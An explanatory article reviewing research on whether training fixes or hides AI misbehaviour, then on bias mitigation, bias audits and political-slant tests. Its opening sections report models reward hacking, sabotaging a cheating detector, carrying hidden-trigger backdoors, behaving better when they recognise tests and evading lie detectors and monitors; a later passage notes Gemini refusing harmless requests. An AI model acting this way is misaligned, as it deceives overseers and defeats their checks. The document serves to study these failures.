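In these experiments, researchers chose bad examples on purpose. Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning could have a similar effect. As *Fixed or just hidden?* describes, the researchers told models how to cheat and then trained them in real coding environments used for Claude. The models learned to cheat and began to misbehave in other ways too. When asked to write a program to detect such cheating, the main model tried to sabotage it in 12% of trials.

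Standard safety training used examples that resembled chats. Afterwards, the models behaved well in chats but still misbehaved on tasks where they acted as agents. Penalising the cheating during training prevented both the cheating and the wider misconduct. However, the cheating in that study was easy to detect, and a penalty may be much less effective against cheating that a monitor often misses.

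The study also tried inoculation prompts, which stopped the spread more reliably than the other remedies, according to Jose and Stastny (2026) in *Shallow Beliefs*. The models still cheated in training but did not misbehave more widely. Jose and Stastny reproduced this with a different model, Llama-3.3-70B, on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. On a misconduct score averaged over several evaluations, models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36, while those trained with inoculation prompts scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. Removing the loopholes from the coding environment also kept misconduct low. Another team found no measurable benefit from inoculation in its replication, so the method's success may depend on the model or the prompt.

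Jose and Stastny then tried to protect a model in advance by fine-tuning it on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as a useful way to find weaknesses in tests. The model seemed to accept this view and defended it even in debate. But after it learned to cheat, its misconduct scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than with no protection. A model's statements about its values are therefore a poor guide to how later training will change it.

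Inoculation also leaves some of the bad behaviour in place. In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan and colleagues found that misconduct was very rare by default but easy to bring back with a prompt such as "You are evil". This is partly by design, since the model is supposed to misbehave only on request. More worryingly, Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless prompts could also bring back the misconduct, including one that told the model to be "a maximally truth-seeking AI".

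Training a model on its own answers, as reinforcement learning does, reduced this problem in GPT-4.1 but not substantially in Qwen3-32B. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own false answers to trivia questions, repeating the inoculation prompt produced harmful answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Similar prompts with a harmless or opposite meaning no longer had any effect.

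### Hidden triggers and models that recognise tests

Before anyone described emergent misalignment, researchers had seen that safety training could leave a bad behaviour hidden. In the 2024 study *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues built models that misbehaved only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. They tried to remove the behaviour with corrective examples, reinforcement learning from human preferences and adversarial training. According to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), none of these methods worked, and adversarial training made the behaviour harder to detect. The adversarial cases did not contain the trigger, so the models learned to recognise the trigger more reliably and to behave well when it was absent.

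*Sleeper Agents* shows that ordinary safety training can fail to remove a hidden behaviour even when researchers know it exists. It does not show how often such behaviours arise by accident, because the researchers planted this one deliberately. Developers have a much better chance of removing a behaviour if they know what triggers it. The corrective examples used by He and colleagues all contained misleading hints, and they removed most of the cheating.

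Signs that a model is being tested can also trigger a change in its behaviour. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research tried to train models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They taught the models written principles against these actions and trained them to reason about the principles before acting. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* reports that OpenAI's o3 took covert actions in 13% of cases before this training and 0.4% afterwards, on evaluations unlike the training tasks. But the model's written reasoning often showed that it recognised the evaluations as tests, and it took fewer covert actions when it did. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

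Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that this training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. In their own experiment, also by Apollo and OpenAI, they measured how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes a grader rewards. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents, one describing a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and the other a grader that rewards honesty. They then gave both copies a coding task that the models could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

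Whether a late version of o3 from a training run without safety training broke its promise depended mostly on what it believed the grader rewarded. The copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task broke its promise 87% of the time, and the other copy did so 9% of the time. For an earlier version from the same run, the figures were 40% and 24%. We can't infer from these results how the released o3 behaves, because it did have safety training.

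It does suggest a way for safety training to fail. If developers penalise the late version whenever it breaks a promise, it might come to value honesty or only learn that this grader checks for it. To find out which, developers would need to change what the model believes about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did, or observe the model when it does not expect to be graded.

### Does training remove a tendency or hide it?

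If training removes a tendency, the bad behaviour should become rarer everywhere, including in situations that resemble the original bad examples. The behaviour should remain common in those situations if training only narrows where the tendency appears.

After training on 10,000 good examples, GPT-4o rarely misbehaved even when the prompt resembled its bad training data, which is close to removal. Mixing good data with bad only hid the problem, since a simple formatting instruction still brought out misbehaviour 22.3% of the time. The timing of a fix may also matter. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identified a pattern of internal activity associated with misconduct. Blocking it throughout fine-tuning cut broad misconduct from 27.7% to zero, but editing the weights afterwards left the tendency in place.

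*Fixed or just hidden?* collects six published experiments that compared training conditions, and the outcome depended on those conditions in all six. In one, developers penalised answers that a lie detector flagged. Models trained with a less accurate detector learned to evade it and deceived in over 85% of their answers, while those trained with a more accurate one became honest. In another, a model evaded a monitor that read its code and one that read both its code and its reasoning, but when the two monitors were used together, its reasoning no longer helped it escape detection.

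The paper also reanalyses 266 training runs in which models earned a reward for passing a visible test of their code. In every run, a detector checked the model's internal activity for signs of deception, and high readings were penalised throughout training. Further tests, which did not affect the reward, checked whether the code worked. A model that passes the visible test much more often than the full set of tests may be cheating, or it may simply write code that fails on harder cases.

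The penalties seem to have helped. In a separate group of 29 runs without a penalty, 21 had a gap of more than 30 percentage points between the two pass rates, compared with 13 of the 90 runs under the strongest penalty. However, 75 of the 119 penalised runs with a low detector reading still had a gap of more than 10 points. Training against a detector can therefore reduce bad behaviour on average, but a low reading from that detector is weak evidence that any particular model has improved.

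## Experiments on reducing bias

Many experiments on reducing bias use classifiers, models that sort people into categories such as likely or unlikely to repay a loan. Deleting sex or race from a classifier's data usually does little to reduce bias, because other details about a person reveal much the same information. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which a model that ignored these attributes was about as unfair as before. Developers can instead change the training data, the training objective or the decisions of the finished model.

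### Changing the data, the objective or the cutoff

In the Adult dataset, which comes from the 1994 US census, 31% of men but only 11% of women have a high income. A model that learns to predict income from it tends to favour men. Reweighting counters this by making some examples count for more than others. An example from group *g* with outcome *y* gets the weight

*w* = P(*g*) × P(*y*) / P(*g*, *y*),

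which is the share of such examples there would be if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by their actual share.

In a dataset of 600 men and 400 women with the Adult rates, 186 men and 44 women would have high incomes, or 23% of everyone. If income were unrelated to sex, 138 men and 92 women would have high incomes. Each high-income woman therefore counts as 92/44, or 2.09 examples, and each high-income man as 138/186, or 0.74. In training, a mistake about a high-income woman counts nearly three times as much as a mistake about a high-income man. The predictions may still differ by sex, because the model also learns from other details that differ between men and women.

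Developers can also penalise unfairness during training, without changing the data. Ordinary training minimises the model's error, or loss, *L*. With a fairness penalty, it minimises *L* + *ηU*, where *U* measures unfairness and *η* sets the weight of the penalty. One choice for *U* is the mutual information between a person's group and the prediction, which is zero when the prediction reveals nothing about the group. Suppose one model has *L* = 0.40 and *U* = 0.05, and another has *L* = 0.44 and *U* = 0.01. At *η* = 0.5 the totals are 0.425 and 0.445, so training favours the more accurate model. At *η* = 2 they are 0.50 and 0.46, so it favours the fairer one. *MIFair* (2026) uses a penalty based on mutual information. In one of its tests, the strongest setting reduced the gap between groups by 96% and lowered accuracy by at most 9.1%.

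A developer can adjust the cutoff without retraining the model. The developer takes past cases with known outcomes, calculates each group's error rates at various cutoffs, and picks a cutoff for each group so that the chosen rates match across groups. The table uses invented counts for a lender that refuses too many creditworthy people in group B. Each group has 1,000 applicants, and the lender approves anyone whose score is above the cutoff.

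| | Group A, cutoff 0.6 | Group B, cutoff 0.6 | Group B, cutoff 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 600 | 400 | 400 |
| Would default | 400 | 600 | 600 |
| Refused, but would repay | 120 (20%) | 160 (40%) | 80 (20%) |
| Approved, but would default | 80 (20%) | 60 (10%) | 150 (25%) |
| Approved in total | 560 | 300 | 470 |
| Correct decisions | 80% | 78% | 77% |

The lower cutoff gives loans to 80 more people in group B who will repay and 90 more who will not. Creditworthy people now have the same chance of a loan in both groups, but the lender makes 170 more loans. If it can afford only the original 860, some people in group A must lose theirs. Separate cutoffs can also be illegal. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cutoffs for different races or sexes on employment tests.

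Adjusting a model's decisions after training is a simple way to reduce bias, and more complex methods may not improve on it. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) ran thousands of evaluations on several datasets. When they adjusted the decisions of the most accurate model available to equalise error rates between groups, no other method they could evaluate was fairer at the same accuracy or more accurate at the same level of fairness. They argue that earlier papers reached other conclusions partly because those papers compared methods that started from different models or enforced fairness to different degrees.

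### How often the methods improve fairness

In a 2022 comparison, Chen and colleagues tested 17 methods for reducing bias on eight prediction tasks. Fairness improved significantly in 46% of cases, but performance, on measures such as accuracy, fell significantly in 53%. Both got worse in 25% of cases. The share of cases in which fairness improved ranged from 24% to 59%, depending on which of four fairness measures was used. No method was best in every case, and the most successful one came first in only 30%.

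Results can be much worse when a model is used on people unlike those in its training data. Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026) tested 12 methods in *FairSelect*, using models that predict strokes in patients with an irregular heartbeat. Black patients made up 9% of the development data and 28% of the test data, which came from other US states and later years. The researchers measured the equalized-odds gap, which is the difference in error rates, across the four combinations of race and sex.

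Only 22.3% of the runs with a single method narrowed the gap, and the average gap grew by 7 percentage points. When methods were combined, 26.2% of runs narrowed the gap, but the average gap grew by 16 points. The same toolkit had narrowed the average gap on synthetic data, but there the researchers had built in biases to suit each method. Developers with real data rarely know which kind of bias is present.

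Some combinations of methods did well. For example, reweighting together with a group of models trained on balanced samples cut one model's gap from 6.3 points to 1.4 without lowering its accuracy. This was among the best of many runs, so it needs confirming on new patients. The paper's figures also warrant some caution, because one unmodified model has a gap of 100 points, the largest possible, and another's starting gap is given as 17.4 points in one part of the paper but implied to be 50 in another.

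For image classifiers, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found that ordinary training with well-chosen settings could match or beat specialised fairness methods. Randomly altering the training images, a routine way to improve accuracy, also made models fairer on several datasets. A study that compares a fairness method with a poorly tuned ordinary model can therefore make the method look better than it is. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) tested language models as classifiers on tables of personal data and found that traditional methods consistently beat those that rely on prompts and well-chosen examples.

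### Groups that nobody targeted

A developer who narrows a gap between men and women may widen one between racial groups. Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023) tested 11 methods for this side effect in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*. When a method targeted one attribute, fairness on the other got worse in 57.5% of cases on average, but even a random change would make it slightly worse about half the time. A more informative figure is the 29.1% of cases in which the damage was large and statistically significant. That figure ranged from 1.7% to 69.2% for individual methods, and reweighting was among the safest at 2.5%.

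One of the riskiest methods, at 68.3%, changes only borderline decisions, in favour of the disadvantaged group. Many borderline cases are white women and non-white men, since both groups are advantaged in one way and disadvantaged in another. If the method targets sex, it approves more of the white women and fewer of the non-white men, so the racial gap grows.

Developers can target two attributes at once, such as race and sex. Researchers then compare every combination, such as white men and non-white women, and report the largest gap. In the 2023 study, reweighting narrowed this gap in 90% of cases, while the borderline method did so in only 6.7%. Accuracy fell only slightly more when developers targeted two attributes than when they targeted one (2.4% against 2.1%). But the F1 score, which the researchers calculated to give the rarer outcome equal weight, fell by 1.7% instead of 0.8%.

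A gap between groups can narrow because the disadvantaged group gains, the advantaged group loses, or both. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods on 32 tasks with one protected attribute and looked at each group separately. The disadvantaged group's selection rate rose significantly in 64% of the 256 method-task combinations and fell in 3%. The advantaged group's rate fell in 52% and rose in 7%. Reweighting, for example, raised the disadvantaged group's average rate from 34.8% to 38.5% and lowered the other group's from 48.9% to 44.6%. Earlier studies of image and text models had found that methods narrowed the gap without helping the disadvantaged group at all.

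In 12 further tasks with two attributes, the selection rate of the least favoured of the four groups rose in 68% of cases and fell in 5%. The second most favoured group's rate rose about as often as it fell. People in the middle groups may therefore gain or lose depending on the method, even when the overall gap narrows.

Reducing bias does not always require making the advantaged group worse off. Chen and colleagues also applied the leading method, MirrorFair, to the disadvantaged group alone and kept the original decisions for everyone else. Compared with applying it to everyone, the disadvantaged group did equally well in nearly every task, and overall accuracy was usually similar. However, the difference in selection rates between the groups was significantly larger in 16 of the 32 tasks, and the overall selection rate rose slightly more. This approach might suit decisions with no fixed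 number of places, but it cannot help an employer with one vacancy.

Zhenpeng Chen led the 2022, 2023 and 2025 studies, which share several datasets, including the 1994 census data and the COMPAS records, so they are weaker evidence than three independent studies would be.

### A review that reports 86% success

Medical studies of bias reduction seem much more encouraging. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviews 35 of them and reports that 86% succeeded. Three studies reported failure and two reported no effect, which leaves 30 successes, or 85.7%, a figure the abstract appears to have rounded down to 85%.

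The review relies on each study's own report of success and also counts partial successes. The studies had no common definition of success or minimum improvement, so one that cut a gap from 20 points to 19 could count the same as one that cut it to two. Many used general performance measures that were not designed to assess fairness, and none reported asking patients or doctors how large a reduction would matter.

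Publication bias may also have raised the success rate, as Gadhoumi and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose researchers run 60 studies and half succeed. If they publish all 30 successes but only five failures, a reviewer will find 35 studies, 86% of them successful. Nobody knows how many failures went unpublished, so this example shows only that the true success rate could be much lower than the published one.

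All 35 studies used past records, and none tested a method in a working clinic. The review's search ended in November 2022, so it covers almost nothing about current language models. The review's 86% is not directly comparable with the 46% in the 2022 comparison, which counted every combination of method, task and measure, including the failures. For a developer who doesn't know whether a method suits the task, 46% is probably the more realistic guide.

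### Bias that survives out of sight

Even an accurate measurement can miss bias that survives in another form. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed this for word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar ways have similar lists. An earlier team had computed a "gender direction" from the differences between pairs such as "he" and "she", and removed it from words that should be neutral. Afterwards "nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to other words stereotyped as female, such as "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

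Gonen and Goldberg trained a classifier on 1,000 words to predict whether a word had originally leaned male or female. Its accuracy on 4,000 other words was 98.3% before the correction and 88.9% after it, compared with 50% for guessing. The correction removed the bias under the definition it used, but a program that screens résumés could still pick up most of the bias.

Language models can pass direct tests for bias and still show it on indirect ones. GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" on 98% of questions where only a stereotype could have suggested an answer. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) then gave it and seven other models tasks adapted from psychology, such as pairing each word in a list with one of two groups. In one example, GPT-4 paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant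 ones with "black".

Other tasks required the models to make a decision. In one, a married couple, Julia and Ben, were to lead two workshops, one on weddings and one on management, and GPT-4 was more likely to suggest Ben for management. Across the eight models, Bai and colleagues found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes in the word pairings, and on 19 of 21 in the decisions. A good score on direct questions is therefore weak evidence that a model is unbiased. The results don't show how often the models discriminate in ordinary use, because the decisions were less biased than the word pairings and few users ask for either in this form.

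Later tests had similar results. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) found little stereotyping on direct measures but significant stereotyping on indirect ones in models that included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, a study of clinical decisions, used the word test, on which a score of zero means no bias. DeepSeek-Chat averaged 0.47 and ChatGPT-4o 0.45, while the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B averaged 0.22, so the more capable models were not less biased.

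Training against bias may make some bias worse. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found in *Aligned but Blind* that alignment training increased implicit bias by making models less aware of race. This is plausible, since a model that does not recognize that a question involves race may not apply what it learned about treating races equally.

### Instructions and internal edits in hiring

A company that screens job applicants with a language model can most easily try to reduce bias by telling the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four such instructions. They gave models the same résumés with names that suggested a different race or sex, and compared how often the models recommended an interview. In a simple set-up, the instructions nearly eliminated the differences between groups.

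The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture, or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared despite the instructions. With text from Meta's careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. These gaps disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, but one returned when the top-10% rule was added. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that reasoning reduces bias only in some cases.

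Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, but neither appeared in its reasoning, so reading the reasoning did not reveal the bias.

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the bias inside four open models:

1. They ran each model on short invented scenarios and averaged its internal signals separately for each race and each sex.
2. For each attribute, they took the difference between the two averages, rescaled it and called the result the attribute's direction, *u*.
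3. They found the midpoint, *b*, between the two groups along that direction.
4. While the model read a real résumé, they moved each internal signal *v* to the midpoint: *v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*.

The edit moves every signal to the midpoint between the two groups' averages along the direction, so if those averages are 3 and 1, every signal ends up at 2. The gaps fell to less than 2.5 points in every test and usually to less than one. The edit also worked on résumés without names that revealed the applicant's group, where membership of a historically Black university's alumni network had created a gap. On a test of general knowledge, two models' scores fell by less than half a point, while those of two versions of Gemma-3 fell by 1.1 and 3.7 points. An employer needs access to a model's internal signals to make the edit, so most customers of closed models cannot use it.

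The method resembles the one that Gonen and Goldberg criticised, but the evidence for it is better because Karvonen and Marks measured the model's decisions directly, on résumés they had not used to find the directions. Information about race may still remain elsewhere in the model and affect other tasks. They compared only Black with white candidates and men with women, and most of their tests lacked the detailed job descriptions that real screening would use.

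### Overcorrection

Attempts to correct bias can also go too far. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people after the chatbot produced pictures of people of colour in Nazi-era German uniforms. Google said it had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Google began restoring the feature that August with a newer image model.

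The tuning would have passed a test that only counted how often Gemini showed people of different races. To detect overcorrection, developers also need to test requests where variety would be wrong, such as one for a picture of a particular historical group.

Karvonen and Marks ran a newer test of the same problem in hiring. Whenever realistic details produced a gap, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. They suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page caused this, but the gaps were about as large without it. Overcorrection during post-training is another possible cause. To test that, researchers would need to compare the same model before and after that training.

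Bai and colleagues found the opposite pattern in GPT-4. When asked to assign a Black and a white candidate to jobs as an executive and a secretary, it was more likely to suggest the white candidate as the executive. The two studies used different tasks and mostly different models, so both results may be right. But a developer who relied on only one of them might adjust a model in the wrong direction.

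Common fairness measures can hide a reversal because they report only the size of a gap. In the lending example, the lower cutoff replaced a 10-point gap in mistaken approvals with a 5-point gap in the other direction. The 2023 and 2025 studies by Chen and colleagues use absolute values, so the change would have counted as an improvement on this measure. Developers can avoid the problem by reporting which group each gap favours.

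## Bias audits of systems in use

Most experiments on reducing bias use old datasets or invented tasks, so they can't show how a system treats the people it makes decisions about today. Auditors try to find out by collecting a system's actual decisions or by sending it test cases. To send test cases, they don't need access to the code or the training data, so outsiders can audit a product even if its maker doesn't cooperate.

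### How an audit works

An auditor first chooses which groups to compare and which outcome to count. If a tool treats men and women alike but rejects older applicants, an audit by sex alone will not reveal the problem. The outcome might be an invitation to interview, a score above some cutoff or a wrong answer.

Records of past decisions show what happened to real people, but a gap between groups does not prove that the tool responded to race or sex, because the groups may also differ in experience or in the jobs they applied for. Matched inputs give better evidence about cause. The auditor submits the same résumé twice and changes only the name or another trait, so any consistent difference in the results must come from that change. But a name can suggest age or social class as well as race, and invented résumés may not resemble the ones an employer receives. For a task with known correct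 answers, such as recognising a face, the auditor can run the system on a labelled test set and compare error rates between groups.

The last step is to calculate the gap and its uncertainty. Suppose an auditor submits each of 1,000 résumés under two names. The tool offers an interview only under the first name for 30 résumés and only under the second for 10. The gap is 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.8 to 3.2. If the tool is a language model, some of those 40 differences may be chance, since the model can give two answers to an identical résumé. Submitting each version several times shows how often that happens. Chance differences should favor each name about equally, so they make the gap harder to measure but don't create one.

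### The impact ratio and small groups

Audits of hiring tools in the United States usually report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If a tool selects 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.42/0.60, or 0.70. Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8, or four fifths, as evidence that a selection method harms a group, according to *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025). This is a rule of thumb, and a lower ratio does not by itself make a tool illegal.

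The ratio is also only an estimate. If the two selection rates are *p₁* and *p₂* and the groups have *n₁* and *n₂* members, the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is roughly

√[(1 − *p₁*)/(*n₁p₁*) + (1 − *p₂*)/(*n₂p₂*)].

Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back from logarithms gives the 95% interval.

| Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
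| 600 of 1,000 | 420 of 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.64 to 0.76 |
| 60 of 100 | 42 of 100 | 0.70 | 0.53 to 0.93 |
| 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.67 | 0.27 to 1.66 |

With 100 people in each group, the tool probably does favour men, but its true ratio could be above 0.8. With ten in each group, the tool might favour women, and selecting one more woman would raise the ratio to 0.83. A tool that selected people by tossing a coin would produce a ratio below 0.8 for one group or the other about 56% of the time with ten people per group, and about 11% of the time with 100. Readers can therefore learn very little from a ratio without knowing how many people it is based on.

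### Face analysis before and after an audit

The best evidence that an audit can lead to a repair comes from tests of software that classifies faces as male or female. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. They used photographs of members of parliament. This set had a much more even mix of sexes and skin tones than other face datasets at the time. The software made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies the results in December 2017 and publicly named the companies two months later.

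Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. In the table, the gap is the highest error rate for any group minus the lowest.

| Company | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
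| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Kairos | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |

At the three named companies, the error rate for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, and it did not rise for any other group. The companies did not have the test photographs, so they could not have trained on them. But they could have built a similar set from the published description, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other kinds of photograph.

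There is strong evidence that the named companies' software improved, and the audit probably hastened the improvement, but the study's design can't show by how much. All three companies released new versions within about seven months, and IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced theirs. Amazon and Kairos, the comparison companies, still had large gaps. But nobody had run this test on their software in 2017, so it is impossible to say whether it had improved less than the others' or even at all. There were also only two of them, and Kairos had responded publicly to the first audit, so the audit had some effect on it too.

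IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its replica of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident, so a customer who uses every answer would see an error rate closer to 16.97%.

Later tests suggest that the repairs were narrow. *Saving Face* (2020) used a different set of photographs and found gaps of 0.25 points for Microsoft and 0.50 for Amazon on the same task. By then, auditors had publicly named Amazon too, and it had released a new version. Clarifai had a gap of 19.1 points. The researchers found large gaps on other tasks, even at companies that had nearly closed theirs on this one. They suggest that outside audits may lead companies to fix only the task that the auditors test.

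In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-recognition algorithms on whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. This result does not show that the earlier repairs had failed, because matching faces is a different task from classifying them by sex. For the same reason, a good score on classification gave police forces no reason to trust the matching.

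The repairs also caused a problem that the test did not measure. To make its training data more varied, IBM assembled a dataset of Flickr photographs without the consent of the people in them. In June 2020, during protests over racial equality, IBM left the face-recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to the police. Withdrawing a product stops its failures, but by then the audits were only one of several pressures on the companies.

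### Language models that screen applicants

Matched inputs suit language models because an auditor can submit thousands of altered résumés cheaply. Results so far differ on which racial group is disadvantaged. Karvonen and Marks found racial gaps in the opposite direction from the one Bai and colleagues found in GPT-4.

Prompt wording can also change an audit's result. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, adding realistic details to the prompt was enough to open gaps between groups. An audit therefore measures the model together with its prompt, and the result may no longer apply if the employer rewrites that prompt. Auditors can prepare for this by testing several realistic prompts and reporting each result separately, since gaps in opposite directions would cancel out in an average.

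Gaps can cancel across jobs as well. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study showing that hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role. An invented example shows one way this could happen:

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 |
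| Warehouse worker | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Both jobs together | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.00 |

The combined ratio is perfect, yet the tool steers Black applicants away from management. An auditor with only the combined figures cannot see this.

Auditors can vary dialect as well as names. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) examines chatbots that serve speakers of some dialects worse than others. Such a chatbot may never reject anyone, so an auditor has to compare the quality of its answers, which is harder to score than a yes-or-no decision.

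### Developers' own tests of political slant

Political slant is even harder to score, because people disagree about what a neutral answer would be. Two developers published tests for it in late 2025, and both used a language model for grading.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging from liberal and emotionally charged, through neutral, to conservative and charged. GPT-5 thinking graded each answer from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias, by looking for five faults:

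- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
- amplifying the user's political language;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering only one side where several legitimate views exist;
- refusing to discuss a political question without good reason.

The older models GPT-4o and o3 had worst-case scores of 0.107 and 0.138, and the two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. All the models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions and worse on charged ones. Charged liberal questions biased the answers more than charged conservative ones did.

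OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. The estimate covers all responses, most of which have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 100 were political, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 1% of political responses showed signs of bias.

The comparison between models is more informative than that figure, but OpenAI controlled every part of it. The company defined bias, wrote the questions and the reference answers used to check the grader, and had GPT-5 thinking grade its own answers. If GPT-5 thinking treats a loaded phrase as neutral, it may both write the phrase and fail to mark it down. OpenAI also says it built the test partly for use in training. Once a developer trains a model to do well on a test, a better score on it is weaker evidence of general improvement.

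Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 matched pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair made the same kind of request from opposing political positions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged the model's even-handedness, Anthropic's term for giving both sides equally helpful answers. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.

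| Model | Even-handedness | Tested with a system prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

The grader did not simply rank its own company's models first. But the comparison with GPT-5 was uneven, because Claude was given instructions to be even-handed in its system prompt and GPT-5 had no system prompt. Anthropic notes that system prompts can appreciably affect the results, so this difference could explain part of a five-point gap between Claude and GPT-5.

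The test also measured how often a model acknowledged opposing views and how often it refused to answer. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of responses and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. Anthropic first published the Sonnet 4.5 figure as 28% and corrected it 11 days later. Refusals ranged from almost none for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4.

To check the grader, Anthropic had GPT-5 score some of the same pairs. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human raters in a similar exercise. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because the six models averaged about 90%, and two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time. Language models trained on much the same text may also make the same mistakes, which agreement between them would not reveal. Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions, so outsiders can repeat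 the test with other graders.

Researchers can also check for bias by asking users. Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two co-authors, in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models' answers on contentious topics. Many models could take a more neutral stance when asked, and more users trusted those answers. The study came out before GPT-5, so it can't confirm or refute OpenAI's improvement. Perceived slant also isn't the same as unequal treatment, since an accurate answer can seem slanted to someone who disagrees with it. Still, ratings from people in both parties would be a useful addition to either company's test, because neither company can train the raters to agree with it.

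### Compulsory audits in New York City

New York City requires bias audits of some hiring tools by law, whereas face-analysis companies were under public pressure to act and OpenAI and Anthropic chose to test themselves. Under the city's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, in force since July 2023, an employer may not use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The audit must give impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day.

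The law sets no minimum impact ratio and doesn't require employers to act on a low one. It doesn't cover age or disability. It also applies only if the tool's output replaces human judgement, overrules it or counts for more than any other factor, and employers decide for themselves whether their tool meets that test.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because some may not use such tools and others may have decided that the law does not cover theirs. The researchers call this "null compliance". Nobody outside a company can tell whether it broke the law, so nobody can calculate how many employers disobey.

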